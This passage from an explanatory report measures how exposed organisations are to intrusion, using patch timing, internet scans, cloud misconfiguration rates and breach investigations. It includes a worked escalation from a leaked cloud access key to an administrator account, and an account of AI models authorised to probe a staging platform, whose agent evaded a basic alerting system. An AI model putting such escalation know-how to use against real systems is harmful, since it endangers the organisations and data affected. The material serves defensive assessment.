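Attackers now often exploit a flaw before a patch is available. Qualys quotes Google's threat analysts, who estimate that first exploitation came on average one day before public disclosure in 2024 and seven days before in 2025. Among 52 flaws for which Qualys had a complete history, attackers exploited 26 before disclosure and another three on the day of disclosure. For 88 percent of the 52, the average organization took longer to patch than attackers took to start exploiting the flaw.

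These comparisons make patching in time look harder than it is for most companies. They include only flaws that somebody exploited, and Qualys says the 52 it studied may be skewed towards well-known ones. Of the 48,172 flaws disclosed in 2025, it counted 357, or 0.74 percent, that were remotely exploitable, had working exploit code and were being used by attackers. The time to first exploitation is also measured to the first victim anywhere in the world, which is rarely an ordinary company such as a maker of pipe parts.

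Follina was a flaw in a Microsoft support tool that attackers could trigger with a Word document. Hackers linked to China used it against selected targets about a month before Microsoft disclosed it in 2022. Russian military intelligence then used it against more than 500 targets in Ukraine, and criminals and ransomware groups began using it later. In Qualys' data, the average affected organization began with about 400 vulnerable machines, had 65 left after three months and 15 after a year. So the attackers most likely to reach Harrow arrived when few vulnerable machines remained and a fix had long been available.

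Defenders sometimes have a long time to patch a flaw before attackers use it. Attackers first used the WebLogic flaw 71 days after disclosure, but the average organization needed 242 days to fix it. CISA's red team got in through a similar patching gap during its three-month exercise.

An attacker could shorten such delays by using AI to write an exploit from the published fix. Libeer describes how people already do a version of this. They compare Windows 11 before and after an update to find the flaw Microsoft fixed, then look for it in Windows 10, where it may never be fixed. Unsupported systems also become easier to recognize remotely because, as runZero points out, they stop changing. This matters especially for AI agents, since most of the difficulty on RangeBench seemed to be working out which weakness each machine had, and an agent that sees a ten-year-old version number on a server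 already has part of the answer.

### Unpatched systems that an attacker can't use

Most inventory and patch statistics come from comparing version numbers with lists of known flaws, so they can count a machine as vulnerable even when attackers cannot exploit the listed flaws on it.

Software with an old version number may already be patched. Linux distributors commonly copy security fixes into the older releases their customers run, so a scanner that reads only the main version number reports flaws that no longer exist. Companies can also buy private patches for products that the maker has abandoned. runZero describes testers who meet an obviously ancient server that "refuses to fall" to decade-old exploits. Such servers are rare and expensive, and from the outside they look the same as neglected ones.

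In other cases the flaw exists but an attack on it fails. The vulnerable feature may be switched off, a filter in front of a web server may block the request that triggers the flaw, or security software may stop the attacker's program when it starts. Qualys reports that only a fraction of highly rated flaws pose a confirmed risk after allowing for such protections. Qualys has a product that does this confirming, but the point is sound, and the long tail of the patch curve therefore includes some machines that companies have deliberately protected in another way.

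The machine may also be out of an intruder's reach. If Harrow put its payroll machine behind a firewall that accepted connections from only two computers in the accounting office, an intruder on a salesperson's laptop could not attack it directly, though every inventory would still list its flaws. This protection depends on the rest of the network, because an intruder who takes over one of the two accounting computers can reach the payroll machine. In 2024, runZero found that printers and network storage devices often pass traffic from one network to another, which can open a path that administrators believe the firewall blocks.

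## Scans of the public internet

Inventories and patch records cover companies that bought an inventory tool or a vulnerability scanner. Internet scanning services send requests to every public address without asking permission, so they also cover companies that have never paid for security. However, they detect only the few machines that each company exposes to the internet.

Shodan, launched in 2009, is a search engine for internet-connected devices. Censys began as a research project at the University of Michigan in 2015 and is now a company. The Shadowserver Foundation is a nonprofit that scans the internet daily and reports vulnerable or infected machines to the people who run their networks.

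### How a scan works

Every public address has 65,536 numbered ports on which a program can accept connections. Websites usually use ports 80 and 443, and Windows remote desktop uses 3389. A scanner sends a short connection request to a port and waits for a reply.

The older and still dominant numbering system, IPv4, has about 4.3 billion addresses. ZMap, a free program released in 2013, made it practical to try them all. Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2024), in *Ten Years of ZMap*, attribute over a third of all internet-wide scanning traffic to it. ZMap is fast partly because it keeps no list of the addresses it has tried. It works through them in an order that comes from repeated multiplication. For a small example, start at 1, multiply by 3 each time, and keep only the remainder after dividing by 7:

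$$1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, 1, \dots$$

ZMap uses a prime number just above 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) to go through internet addresses in scrambled order, reaching each one once before the series repeats. It only has to store its current position, and the scrambled order keeps any single network from getting a burst of requests. However, ZMap can't detect when a request gets lost, and its makers expected it to miss about 3 percent of the services that would have replied.

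*Censys* (Durumeric, Clark and colleagues, 2025) describes a scanner that sends about 26.5 million requests per second. It tries roughly 200 ports on every address each day. Trying all 65,536 takes nine months, so Censys also uses statistical models to guess where else services are likely to be.

A reply shows only that something is there, so Censys next tries up to about 200 protocols, one at a time, until it can exchange a few messages with the program. The program often responds with its name and version, or with a web page that has a device's model number in the title. Censys compares the response with more than 10,000 known patterns to identify the product.

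The service then looks up the version in lists of known flaws. For example, servers running Jenkins, a tool for building software, send their version number with every page. Shadowserver's *Vulnerable HTTP Report* marks a Jenkins server as vulnerable to a 2023 flaw if the version number falls in the affected range. The scanner doesn't try the attack, which could damage the machine.

To find the owner, the service checks public registries that record who holds each block of addresses. For Harrow's website, which runs on a rented server, the registry lists the hosting company.

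### Exposure counts

Arakas, Pallis and colleagues (2026), in *The Last of the Apaches*, searched Censys data for unsupported versions of six common server programs. At least 6 million of the 44.3 million hosts that ran any of the six had an unsupported version. The counts for January 2026 were:

| Program | Use | Hosts on an end-of-life version | Share of the program's hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nginx | web server | 3,563,956 | 17.28% |
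| PHP | programming language for websites | 1,969,278 | 60.91% |
| Apache | web server | 543,086 | 5.37% |
| MariaDB | database | 202,402 | 17.05% |
| MySQL | database | 31,000 | 1.30% |
| Squid | web cache | 3,033 | 0.06% |

The end-of-life shares partly reflect how each project defines support. Apache has supported the same branch, 2.4, since 2012, so a 2.4 server that nobody has updated since 2013 doesn't count as end-of-life. PHP stops supporting each branch after a few years.

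Microsoft's web server, IIS, is not among the six. On March 23, 2026, Shadowserver's *Over 511 000 End-of-Life Microsoft IIS instances seen in our daily scans* (2026) reported over 511,000 unsupported copies. More than 227,000 of them were too old for Microsoft's paid support extension. The rest may still get fixes if their owners pay.

SANS Internet Storm Center (2025) tracked Shodan's count of addresses vulnerable to a 2021 flaw in Microsoft Exchange mail servers. The count dropped around the end of April 2023, and the author is almost certain that the drop was linked to Microsoft ending support for Exchange 2013 earlier that month. Old servers can therefore disappear when support ends, although the author advises treating Shodan's numbers with caution.

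Counts of remote-access and management systems are much smaller. Shadowserver (2026) found over 17,100 F5 BIG-IP APM devices, which staff use to log in from outside, and about 2,000 FortiClient EMS servers, which manage security software on a company's computers. Attackers were exploiting flaws in both products. Shadowserver warned that these figures include patched systems, so they are upper limits on the number of vulnerable ones. The same caution applies to the more than 8,500 exposed SharePoint servers that Bleeping Computer reported in an August article included in Shadowserver's *Media Coverage*.

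Some services are risky simply because they are old. In April 2026, nearly 6 million servers still offered FTP, an old file transfer method that often doesn't encrypt passwords, according to VPN Central's *Nearly 6 million internet-facing FTP servers remain exposed in 2026, Censys warns* (2026).

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

On October 21, 2026, PHP's developers released fixes for two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) reports that the company's network blocked its first attempt to exploit them more than three hours before the release. The fixes covered four branches, 8.2 to 8.5. All older branches were already out of support, according to HeroDevs' *PHP End-of-Life Dates* (2026).

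Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* sorts PHP services by the version they report and updates its totals hourly. It counts a service as patched when a scan finds a fixed version where an earlier scan found an affected one. PHP 8.1 and older branches have no official fix, so services running them count as patched only if their owners move to a newer branch, which can break a website's code.

The January counts give an idea of how many hosts that leaves exposed. If 61 percent of PHP hosts were still on unsupported branches in October, at least 61 percent would remain on affected versions after a month, even if everybody else patched at once. A more realistic guess for the others is Qualys' latest curve, on which 35 percent of flaws known to be under attack were still open after 28 days. The exposed share would then be

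$$0.61 + 0.39 \times 0.35 \approx 0.75,$$

or three in four. This assumes that nobody left an old branch during the month or the nine months before it. The number of hosts on unsupported PHP had fallen from 2.48 million in October 2024 to 1.84 million in September 2025. It then rose to 1.97 million in January 2026, probably because PHP 8.1 had just lost support. The true share is therefore likely to be somewhat lower.

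Software is more likely to be up to date if it updates itself. Censys' *Why Are WordPress Sites Still Running EOL PHP?* looked at sites that reveal their versions of both PHP and WordPress, a self-updating program for running websites. Over 30 percent had a recent version of WordPress, but the most common PHP version was 7.4, which lost support in 2022. Automatic updates still miss some sites. WordPress pushed out a fix for a serious flaw in its own software in 2026, but in mid-August about 18 percent of the checked sites on affected versions still lacked it, according to the hosting firm Falcon Internet.

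Few of the exposed PHP servers seem to have been easy to attack. By October 25, CrowdSec had seen PHP2Shell requests from 1,187 IP addresses. It found no mass exploitation and no public attack that worked reliably on PHP's default settings.

By contrast, the count of servers probably compromised through an earlier flaw fell quickly. In April 2026, attackers broke into servers running cPanel, the control panel that hosting companies give their customers. Two days after the fix came out, Shadowserver counted about 44,000 cPanel addresses that had attacked its decoy servers and were probably compromised. Three days later the count was 3,540, according to the newsletter Patch Day Alert. Patching can be quick when few companies have to act, and Censys' *cPanel and WHM Authentication Bypass Allow Remote Admin Access* (2026) reports that nine hosting firms ran nearly half of the visible cPanel hosts.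 But a server that stops attacking decoys also drops out of the count, even if it is still compromised, so the fall overstates how many servers were repaired.

### Errors that make counts too high

A scan database can still list a service after it goes offline. In August 2024, Durumeric and colleagues looked up 10,000 random IP addresses in five search engines and checked whether the listed services were still online.

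| Search engine | Services it reported | Share still live and correct | Estimated live services, without duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 794 million | 92% | 730 million |
| Shodan | 810 million | 68% | 550 million |
| Fofa | 3.1 billion | 20% | 403 million |
| ZoomEye | 3.5 billion | 10% | 346 million |
| Netlas | 877 million | 49% | 270 million |

Censys had the lowest total but the most live services. Its own staff ran the test, but Arakas and colleagues, who had access to both Censys and Shodan, also judged Censys more accurate.

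Loose labeling rules can inflate a count even more. Shodan reported 216,000 devices running CODESYS, a system for industrial controllers, but the researchers could confirm only 2,600. Shodan looked on one port for the words "operating" and "system", which also appear on many ordinary web pages.

Honeypots are decoy servers that imitate weak machines to attract attackers, and they are more likely than real servers to show old software. Arakas and colleagues cite an estimate that 15 to 25 percent of internet-facing servers are honeypots, and conclude that at least 75 percent of the outdated servers they found are probably real. That doesn't follow, because honeypots can make up a larger share of outdated servers than of all servers. If 20 of 100 servers are honeypots, all showing outdated versions, and 8 of the 80 real servers are outdated, a scan finds 28 outdated servers, of which 71 percent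 are honeypots. The estimate also comes from a paper on industrial control systems, where honeypots may be more common than among web servers.

Some machines reply on almost every port with the same meaningless answer. They made up only 0.2 percent of hosts in Censys' test, but a single machine that answers on all 65,536 ports adds 65,536 services to the count. Censys filters such machines out.

Scans can count a device several times if its address changes. If a controller on a mobile network gets a new address every day, a database that keeps records for a month may list it 30 times. Censys removes a service about three days after it stops replying, which limits the repetition to a few entries. Scans can also overcount vulnerable servers, because fixes on Linux often leave the version number unchanged.

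### Errors that make counts too low

Censys estimates that its scans find 98 percent of services on the ten most popular ports but 62 percent of services across all ports. Most services are on unusual ports, and fewer than 3 percent of web services use port 80. If Harrow's administrators moved remote desktop from port 3389 to port 40,123, a scan of the standard port would miss it, but an attacker who tried every port on Harrow's address would find it within minutes or hours.

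Most websites respond properly only to visitors who request them by domain name, because hosting companies put many sites on one IP address. A scanner that knows only the address can miss all of them. Censys therefore collects names from public records and checks those sites separately, at least once a month. Shared hosting also distorts counts of owners. If one server with an old PHP version hosts 300 small businesses, a scan counts one outdated host and may list only the hosting company as an organization at risk.

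Network owners can also refuse to be scanned. Censys has removed the address ranges of 39 organizations at their request, about 0.03 percent of all addresses. Carnegie Mellon University is among the largest of these organizations. Networks that block scanners without asking to be removed are harder to count. Censys scans from North America, Europe and Asia, partly because some networks accept connections only from certain regions.

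Servers that hide their version number cause a larger error, because Arakas and colleagues treated all of them as supported, which makes their totals of outdated servers too low. They also took their list of versions from a website that left out several unsupported Nginx branches, and later estimated that this had hidden 3 million hosts. Adding those hosts would raise Nginx's end-of-life share from 17 percent to about 32 percent. I think such undercounts outweigh the other errors in a count based on Censys, so the number of outdated servers is probably too low, even though attackers could not break into all of them.

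Changes in scanning can also look like changes in exposure. Censys listed 275 million services in 2015 and 794 million in its recent data, but it now checks far more ports than the few it started with.

### Predicting breaches from outside

If outside scans show how well a company runs its whole network, they should help predict which companies get breached. *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (Liu, Sarabi and colleagues, 2015) tested this on more than 1,000 publicly reported incidents from August 2013 to December 2014.

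"Cloudy with a Chance of Breach" uses five signs of poor network management from the first half of 2013, such as mail servers that forward anybody's email and websites with untrusted certificates. It also uses blacklists of addresses that had sent spam, hosted phishing pages or scanned other networks. At one setting, a program trained on the resulting 258 features per organization caught 90 percent of the victims of security incidents and wrongly flagged 10 percent of the other organizations.

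Those rates are of limited use for judging a single company, because reported victims are rare. Applied to all 2.6 million entries in the researchers' table of address owners, the program would flag about 260,000 organizations that had no reported incident, along with 900 of 1,000 victims. Only one in 290 flagged organizations would be a known victim. A flagged organization would still be about 80 times as likely as an unflagged one to be a known victim. That difference is useful to an insurer with thousands of customers, and Durumeric and colleagues report that insurers use scan data to set premiums.

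The incidents were also mostly of a kind that an outside scan is well suited to predicting. In the largest of the three collections of reports the researchers used, over half of the roughly 700 incidents were attacks on web applications. In the other two, nearly half were defaced websites or floods of traffic, which don't require an intruder to get into the internal network.

Assigning incidents to networks may also have made prediction easier. When somebody defaced the city website of Mansfield, Ohio, the researchers had to label the whole network of its hosting company, Linode, as the victim. A big hosting company has many customers who might be attacked and many who might send spam, so the program could do well partly by recognizing large networks.

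*Predicting cyber security incidents using feature-based characterization of network-level malicious activities*, by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, attempts a similar prediction using only spam, phishing and scanning activity. Mingyan Liu, who worked on both studies, later presented more detailed forecasts in *Forecasting Cybersecurity Incidents* (2019). These extend the original work but don't replicate it independently.

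### What scans miss inside a network

Most office networks use address translation, which lets many devices share one public address and normally blocks connections that start outside. *Calcium Vulnerability Scanner (CVS)* (2019) notes that address translation makes port scanning useless for many devices. At Harrow, a scan would find the remote-access server and perhaps nothing else among 250 devices. It would miss the payroll machine, and it couldn't detect a service account with too many rights because accounts don't have addresses.

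Networks A, B and C from the earlier example could look identical from outside, although one has no path to domain administrator and another has a path of three easy steps. A scan could have found the unpatched web service through which CISA's red team entered during its three-month exercise, but not the login keys in the file store or the server that kept other machines' tickets.

Liu and colleagues argue that visible misconfigurations point to a lack of good policies, and it is reasonable to expect a company with a neglected web server to have neglected machines inside its network. But these studies give no figure for estimating the condition of internal machines from that of public servers. Arakas and colleagues say that systems hidden from the internet may be in better or worse condition than those they counted. Many of the servers they counted are also rented machines at cloud and hosting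 companies, with no office network behind them, so the 61 percent for PHP can't be applied to the computers inside a company like Harrow.

Scans from outside a network are most informative about the first step of an intrusion. AISI's ranges leave out this step because they start after initial access. Attackers also use the search engines built on these scans to find vulnerable services, and Censys now restricts who can search its data on vulnerabilities and industrial systems.

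## Scans of cloud accounts

An internet scan can find a server that a company rents from Amazon or Microsoft, but it can't read the settings of the cloud account that controls the server. Cloud security vendors can read those settings because their customers give them access. Suppose Harrow Fittings moved its order system to Amazon Web Services (AWS) in 2018. Its account now holds six rented servers, a database, a few small programs and forty storage buckets, which are file containers that each have their own internet address.

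### Identities in place of an internal network

In Harrow's office, an intruder on a salesperson's laptop can attack only machines the laptop can reach. In a cloud account, people and programs do nearly everything by sending requests to the provider, which checks who sent each one and whether the sender has permission. Providers accept these requests from the whole internet by design, as Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) points out, so an intruder can use a stolen credential from anywhere. Cloud accounts therefore rely on permissions for much of the protection that firewalls provide in an office.

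Each sender is an identity, either a person or a program. Some identities prove themselves with an access key, a pair of codes that works like a username and password. Others take on a role, a set of permissions that comes with temporary credentials. Written policies set the permissions. Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026), in *Permissions on the Loose*, break a policy statement into an identity, some actions, a resource, and the word "allow" or "deny". For example, a statement can allow Harrow's order program to read files in the orders bucket. An asterisk can replace a list of actions. Applied to AWS's storage service, it grants all 106 of that service's actions, and on its own it grants every action in every service.

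The provider is responsible for the buildings, the hardware and the software that keeps customers apart, while Harrow is responsible for its identities, its permissions and the patches on its rented servers. If Harrow lets the whole internet read a bucket, the provider's system is still working as designed.

Default settings affect how exposed a cloud account is, because many customers never change them. The *2026 Cloud Security Index* (Andrew, 2026) used a year of data from 3,000 organizations that the security firm Intruder scans. It found at least one exposed service in 76 percent of AWS accounts but only 8 percent of Google Cloud accounts. Andrew attributes part of the gap to Google's safer defaults.

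### Five common faults

**Publicly readable storage.** Harrow made one bucket public so that customers could download drawings of its parts. Two years later, an employee saved a list of customer orders in it. AWS has blocked public access to new buckets by default since April 2023, and Microsoft Azure has done the same for new storage accounts since November 2023. The AWS change does not cover older buckets (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025, *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study*), so Harrow's remains public.

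**Long-lived access keys.** In 2019 a contractor created a key for a nightly file-upload script. The key never expires, and nobody has replaced it. Tenable's *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* reports that the share of organizations with unused or unrotated keys for identities with dangerous permissions fell from 84 percent in 2024 to 65 percent.

Yeboah-Duako and Datta describe a task-list application made of five small programs. Each program needed one permission, but the developer gave all five the same six permissions, so the program that only displays tasks could also delete them.

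One of Harrow's 180 employees never set up multi-factor sign-in, which requires a second check at login, so anyone who guesses that employee's password can sign in. Microsoft's cloud directory often controls email and office systems too, so the damage may spread beyond the cloud. In late 2023 the Midnight Blizzard hackers got into Microsoft's own network through an old test account without the second check.

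**Trust in outside accounts.** Harrow pays a firm to monitor its cloud costs and gave the firm's account a role that can read every bucket, although the firm only needs the bills. Anyone who breaks into the firm can therefore read Harrow's files. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2024) found an average of 10.2 vendor roles per organization, with a median of 3.

### From a leaked key to the whole account

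Harrow's contractor pasted the access key into the upload script and stored the script in a code repository. Years later a colleague makes the repository public, forgetting that the key is in it. Intruders run programs that search public code for keys, and one of these programs finds Harrow's.

The intruder checks with the cloud provider what the leaked key can do. The key can upload files and, because the contractor was in a hurry, also change the order program. That program runs under its own role, which can create users because whoever installed it in 2018 used a wildcard (an asterisk) in the role's permissions. The intruder changes the program to create a new administrator account. Deleting the leaked key then doesn't lock the intruder out, because they can still use the new account.

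No step needed a software flaw or, unlike the takeover in Devore's example, an administrator logging in somewhere. Harrow could have broken the chain by deleting the key, removing the script's right to change the order program, or narrowing the program's role. Andrew mentions a real incident in which an attacker used exposed credentials to gain administrator rights in under ten minutes and took over 19 identities.

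Another defense is a data perimeter, a rule that rejects valid credentials when a request comes from an unexpected network or account. In 2026, 55 percent of organizations in Datadog's data had one somewhere in AWS, up from 40 percent a year earlier. Most of these perimeters covered only particular buckets or connections, and only 2.3 percent used the main organization-wide mechanism.

Once inside a cloud account, intruders often act differently than they would in an office network. Datadog's researchers saw them check how much email an account could send, so that they could use it for phishing. They also saw intruders sell the access or mine cryptocurrency at the victim's expense.

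### One faulty resource in a hundred

Some cloud statistics give the share of resources with a fault. Others, like Picus's figure for cracked passwords, give the share of organizations that have at least one. Suppose 1 percent of resources have a fault, and that each organization holds 500 resources. If the faults fall at random, the share of organizations with at least one is

$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 0.993,$$

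or 99 percent. An organization with 50 resources and the same standard of care would have a fault only 39 percent of the time.

Real faults cluster, which lowers the share of companies affected. If one company in ten had a fault in a tenth of its resources and the other nine had none, the rate per resource would still be 1 percent, but only 10 percent of companies would be affected. Datadog's 2024 data show strong clustering in the use of an AWS protection that makes it harder to steal a rented server's temporary credentials. Of the organizations studied, 23 percent required it on every server and 22 percent required it on none.

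Orca Security's *2025 State of Cloud Security Report* (2025) classes a machine as neglected if it has an unsupported operating system or has gone 180 days without patches. On average, 32 percent of cloud assets were neglected, and 95 percent of organizations had at least one neglected virtual machine. At a rate of 32 percent, an organization with only eight machines would have a 95 percent chance of at least one being neglected, so the 95 percent figure adds almost no information to the 32 percent figure.

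The table compares the two kinds of rate. It also draws on Tenable's *The Cloud and AI Velocity Trap* (2026), Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) and Orca Security's *2024 State of Cloud Security Report*, which the Cloud Security Alliance (2024) summarized. A dash means these sources give no rate.

| Fault | Share of resources or identities | Source | Share with at least one | Source |
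|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public storage | 1.48% of AWS buckets | Datadog, 2024 | 21% of organizations, counting only buckets with sensitive data | Orca Security, 2024, via Cloud Security Alliance |
| Old or unused keys | 30% of AWS users with a key have one over three years old | Datadog, 2026 | 65% of organizations, counting only identities with dangerous permissions | Tenable, 2026 |
| Excess permissions | 18% of AWS servers | Datadog, 2024 | 83% of AWS accounts have a policy that allows its holder to gain more rights | Andrew, 2026 |
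| Excess permissions | 52% of non-human and 37% of human identities | Tenable, 2026 | — | |
| Excess permissions | 99% of 680,000 identities | Palo Alto Networks, 2026 | — | |
| No multi-factor sign-in | — | | 55% of Azure accounts | Andrew, 2026 |
| Outside accounts with excess permissions | 10% of vendor roles | Datadog, 2024 | 53% of organizations | Tenable, 2026 |

Several of these pairs of figures are more consistent than they seem. If 10 percent of vendor roles are faulty, as Datadog found, an organization with the median 3 roles would have a 27 percent chance of having at least one faulty role, and one with 10 roles would have a 65 percent chance. Tenable's 53 percent lies between the two, although the firms define the fault differently.

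The same method reconciles the storage figures. Tenable (2025) found sensitive data in 9 percent of public cloud storage. If about a tenth of the 1.48 percent of buckets that are public hold such data, then 0.15 percent of all buckets are public and contain sensitive data. An organization with 160 buckets would have a 21 percent chance of having at least one, and Harrow, with forty, would have a 6 percent chance.

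The three rates for excess permissions don't all measure the same thing. Palo Alto Networks appears to count any permission that an identity doesn't need, which nearly every identity has. Tenable counts only excess permissions it rates as critical. Datadog's 18 percent covers rented servers whose permissions would let an intruder read far too much data, move to other servers or take over the account. Account takeover, the most serious of these risks, applied to 2.8 percent.

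The share of servers matters more when an intruder has broken into a single server, since most servers would not lead straight to control of the account. An intruder with a credential that can list everything could pick the weakest target, so the share of organizations matters more in that case.

### How many of the faults matter

Some of the highest rates measure how often a second safeguard is missing. In Andrew's data, 81 percent of AWS accounts had not turned on the account-wide block on public storage. But Datadog found in 2024 that 79 percent of buckets had a block, either account-wide or on the bucket itself. An account without the account-wide block can still have most of its buckets closed, and many of the open ones are meant to be open because they hold images for a website.

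*The State of Cloud Risk 2026* (2026), by Wiz, another cloud security firm, tests how many serious-looking findings give an attacker a real opportunity. Wiz took its high-priority alerts in four categories and kept only those with aggravating conditions, such as a connection to the internet or access to sensitive data, which removed more than half. In 30 percent of cloud environments, an intruder could reach something important through at least one machine exposed to the internet. Orca Security found that 76 percent of organizations had a public-facing asset from which an attacker could move to others, but it counted these assets whether or not the route led to anything valuable.

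As with inventory tools, the figures cover only what customers choose to connect. Harrow might connect the order system and forget a test account that a developer opened with a company credit card. Wiz's sample includes over 65 percent of the hundred largest American companies, so it represents those companies better than it represents Harrow.

Yeboah-Duako and Datta studied 789 open-source AWS applications rather than customer data. They compared each application's code with the permissions its developers had requested. Of the applications, 47.7 percent requested more permissions than their code used, and 18.8 percent had unneeded permissions that could help an intruder gain further rights. The average application had 419 permissions and needed fewer than two, but most of that gap comes from asterisks (wildcards), one of which can add thousands of permissions. The applications came from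 public repositories with at least ten stars, which users give to mark approval. Some may be demonstrations that never handled real data, so the rates are better evidence of how developers write policies than of what companies run.

### Old settings in new systems

Cloud accounts are newer than most office networks, but they accumulate outdated systems and settings in much the same way. Safer defaults applied to new AWS servers without changing existing ones, so in 2024 the credential protection was compulsory on 42 percent of servers launched in the previous two weeks but on only 10 percent of those more than a year old.

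The average organization required the protection on 47 percent of its servers, but only 32 percent of all servers had it. Organizations with many servers must have protected a smaller share of them than organizations with few, which an average across organizations does not show.

Old access keys show a similar pattern. Among AWS users who have an access key, the share with one more than three years old rose from 20 percent in 2023 to 30 percent in 2026. This share can rise without any increase in the number of old keys. If a company with two old keys and eight newer ones deletes five of the newer ones, its share of old keys doubles from 20 to 40 percent, although its security has improved. Other data suggest that security is improving. In 2026, 63 percent of organizations had their staff sign in to AWS only through a central login system, up from 55 percent in 2024.

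Companies usually split their cloud into several accounts, with one management account that can control the rest. In 2026, 14 percent of organizations ran servers in the management account, up from 9 percent a year earlier. An intruder who takes over one of those servers may be able to reach every other account.

Datadog also found that the median cloud service had 4 serious known software flaws in February 2026 and 16 in November. AI models had helped researchers find far more flaws in existing software, so a service's count could rise from 4 to 16 even if the company changed nothing. The count depends on how many flaws researchers have found as well as on how much companies neglect their software, so comparisons with earlier years are now unreliable.

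### Earlier studies of open storage

Before security firms published such rates, academics tried to measure open storage from outside. They could not scan it as ZMap scans the internet, because buckets have names instead of numbered addresses. Names can be up to 64 characters long, which allows roughly $10^{101}$ possibilities, so researchers have to guess which names exist.

In 2018, Continella and colleagues published a scanner that guessed the names of cloud storage buckets by combining random short strings with dictionary words. Cable, Gregory and colleagues rebuilt it for *Stratosphere* (2021) and found that more than 99 percent of the real names it guessed had only three or four characters, while 98 percent of the bucket names in records of ordinary internet traffic were longer. Vulnerable public buckets were also twice as likely as other public buckets to have names that were hard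 to guess, so earlier estimates had missed many of them.

Cable and colleagues wrote a program that guesses bucket names as if they were passwords. It learned the patterns in known names, such as a company name followed by "backup", and used them to guess new ones. It found 5.8 times as many buckets that strangers could alter as the older method did. Across all their sources, the researchers collected 2.1 million buckets, and 10.6 percent of the public ones contained files whose names suggested sensitive data, such as private keys or database copies. They did not open the files, so some may have been harmless.

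The researchers also set up 35 vulnerable buckets. Strangers began probing them within 24 hours, while AWS took four months to warn the researchers that the buckets were open. *Using Honeybuckets to Characterize Cloud Storage Scanning in the Wild* (2023) also used decoy buckets, and found that outsiders both guess bucket names and collect names that have leaked into other data. Unlike the vendors' data, these studies include companies that never bought a security product. But they predate the safer defaults of 2023, so their rates are out of date.

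### AI models against AISI's own platform

Most scanning tools compare settings with a list of known faults. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a more open-ended search, in which teams spent two weeks examining a staging copy of the institute's research platform on AWS. The copy held no real data but had the same defenses as the live system. The teams assumed an attacker who already had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted other researchers' data or credentials.

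In the first of three methods, a coding agent read the platform's source code and reported weaknesses. In the second, a model working on its own inside the staging system tried to reach information that a researcher should not see. In the third, a security researcher directed a model, approved each action and followed up the best leads by hand.

The source-code review produced the most reports rated "high" or "critical", and the most false alarms. An experienced engineer judged many of the problems less serious than the model had rated them, or impossible to exploit. Some were deliberate trade-offs, and other parts of the code already dealt with some of the rest. The review was the easiest method to start, but it became the most labor-intensive because checking the reports took so much of the most experienced engineers' time.

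The two methods that used the running system found the same serious flaw in how the platform kept users apart. An ordinary user could chain five steps to get into other users' work and data without the victims doing anything. AISI's engineers could follow the path but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it for under £150 in usage fees, and fees for the whole project were under £1,000. Neither sum includes staff time.

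This is better evidence about real systems than a range score, because nobody had planted the flaw or knew that a path existed. However, it comes from one platform, whose builders knew where to point the models and how to check the results. A basic commercial alerting system raised no alarm about the autonomous agent. A more advanced one flagged some of the agent's behavior, including repeated attempts to take on other identities, so someone reading the alerts might have noticed a real intruder working the same way.

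## Breach investigations: how intruders got in

Breach investigations identify the weaknesses that intruders actually used, at least for the first step, while scans of networks and cloud accounts find weaknesses that an intruder could use. Several security firms regularly publish figures on initial access vectors, the ways intruders first got in. In their reports published in 2026, exploited software flaws account for 16 to 32 percent of break-ins, and the firms disagree about which vector is most common.

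### Working backward from the damage

Suppose Harrow's staff arrive on a Monday to find their files encrypted and a ransom note on every screen. An investigator starts with the damage and works back in time. The domain controller's log shows that someone used the backup program's account to send the encrypting program to every computer at two on Sunday morning. The login to that account came from the file server. Eleven days earlier, someone had used a salesperson's account to reach the file server through the remote-access server.

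The investigator now knows the intruder's route but not how the intruder got the salesperson's password. A phishing email may still be in the mailbox, or a program that steals saved passwords may still be on the laptop. If the intruder guessed the password, the remote-access server should have recorded many failed logins. If criminals stole the password in 2022 from another website where the salesperson also used it, Harrow's machines hold no trace of the theft.

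Missing logs often keep investigators from learning how an intruder got in. *Nowhere, man* (2026), the security firm Sophos's yearly review of its cases, reports that cases with logs lost because systems kept them too briefly doubled in a year. The main cause was firewalls that by default kept logs for seven days, or in some cases 24 hours. Cisco Talos (2026), the research and response arm of the network equipment maker, found domain controllers that kept security logs for only a few hours. Some intruders had also deleted logs that existed only on the machine they controlled. Logging was inadequate in 42 percent of Talos's cases from April to June 2026, and in several of these the investigators could not establish how the intruder got in.

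*M-Trends 2026* (2026), from the Google-owned investigation firm Mandiant, reports a median of 14 days between an intruder's arrival and discovery. In 58.5 percent of its cases the gap was longer than a week, so a firewall that kept logs for seven days would have lost its record of the intruder's entry. The real gaps are probably longer, because investigators can only count from the earliest trace they find.

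Some vectors are also easier to prove than others. An attack on a web server usually leaves an odd request in the log and often a file on the disk, but a stolen password produces an ordinary login. Stolen passwords therefore probably account for a larger share of the unsolved cases than of the solved ones.

### Five sets of cases

Verizon's 2026 report has by far the most cases, with more than 22,000 breaches from November 2024 to October 2025. Almost a hundred contributors supplied the data, including response firms, police forces and insurance brokers. Verizon counts an incident as a breach if data reached someone who had no right to it. Its figures on initial access exclude employees' errors and misuse, which leaves about 20,000 breaches.

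Mandiant's clients in 2025 were most often technology companies, followed by finance, professional services and healthcare. The firm reports its work as more than 500,000 hours, and its percentages imply that it probably conducted 412 investigations. The smallest of its 17 industry shares is 0.2 percent, which requires at least 400 investigations. A total of 412 reproduces all 17 shares to the first decimal, as well as all six shares in a separate breakdown of how long intruders went unnoticed, although some larger totals would fit too.

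Sophos analyzed 661 cases from the same twelve months that Verizon covered. Of these, 84 percent came from organizations with fewer than 1,000 employees, and manufacturers were the largest group, so Harrow would be a typical client. Sophos was already monitoring the customer's network in about two thirds of the cases. It also publishes its raw data, with details removed to protect clients, so outsiders can check its categories.

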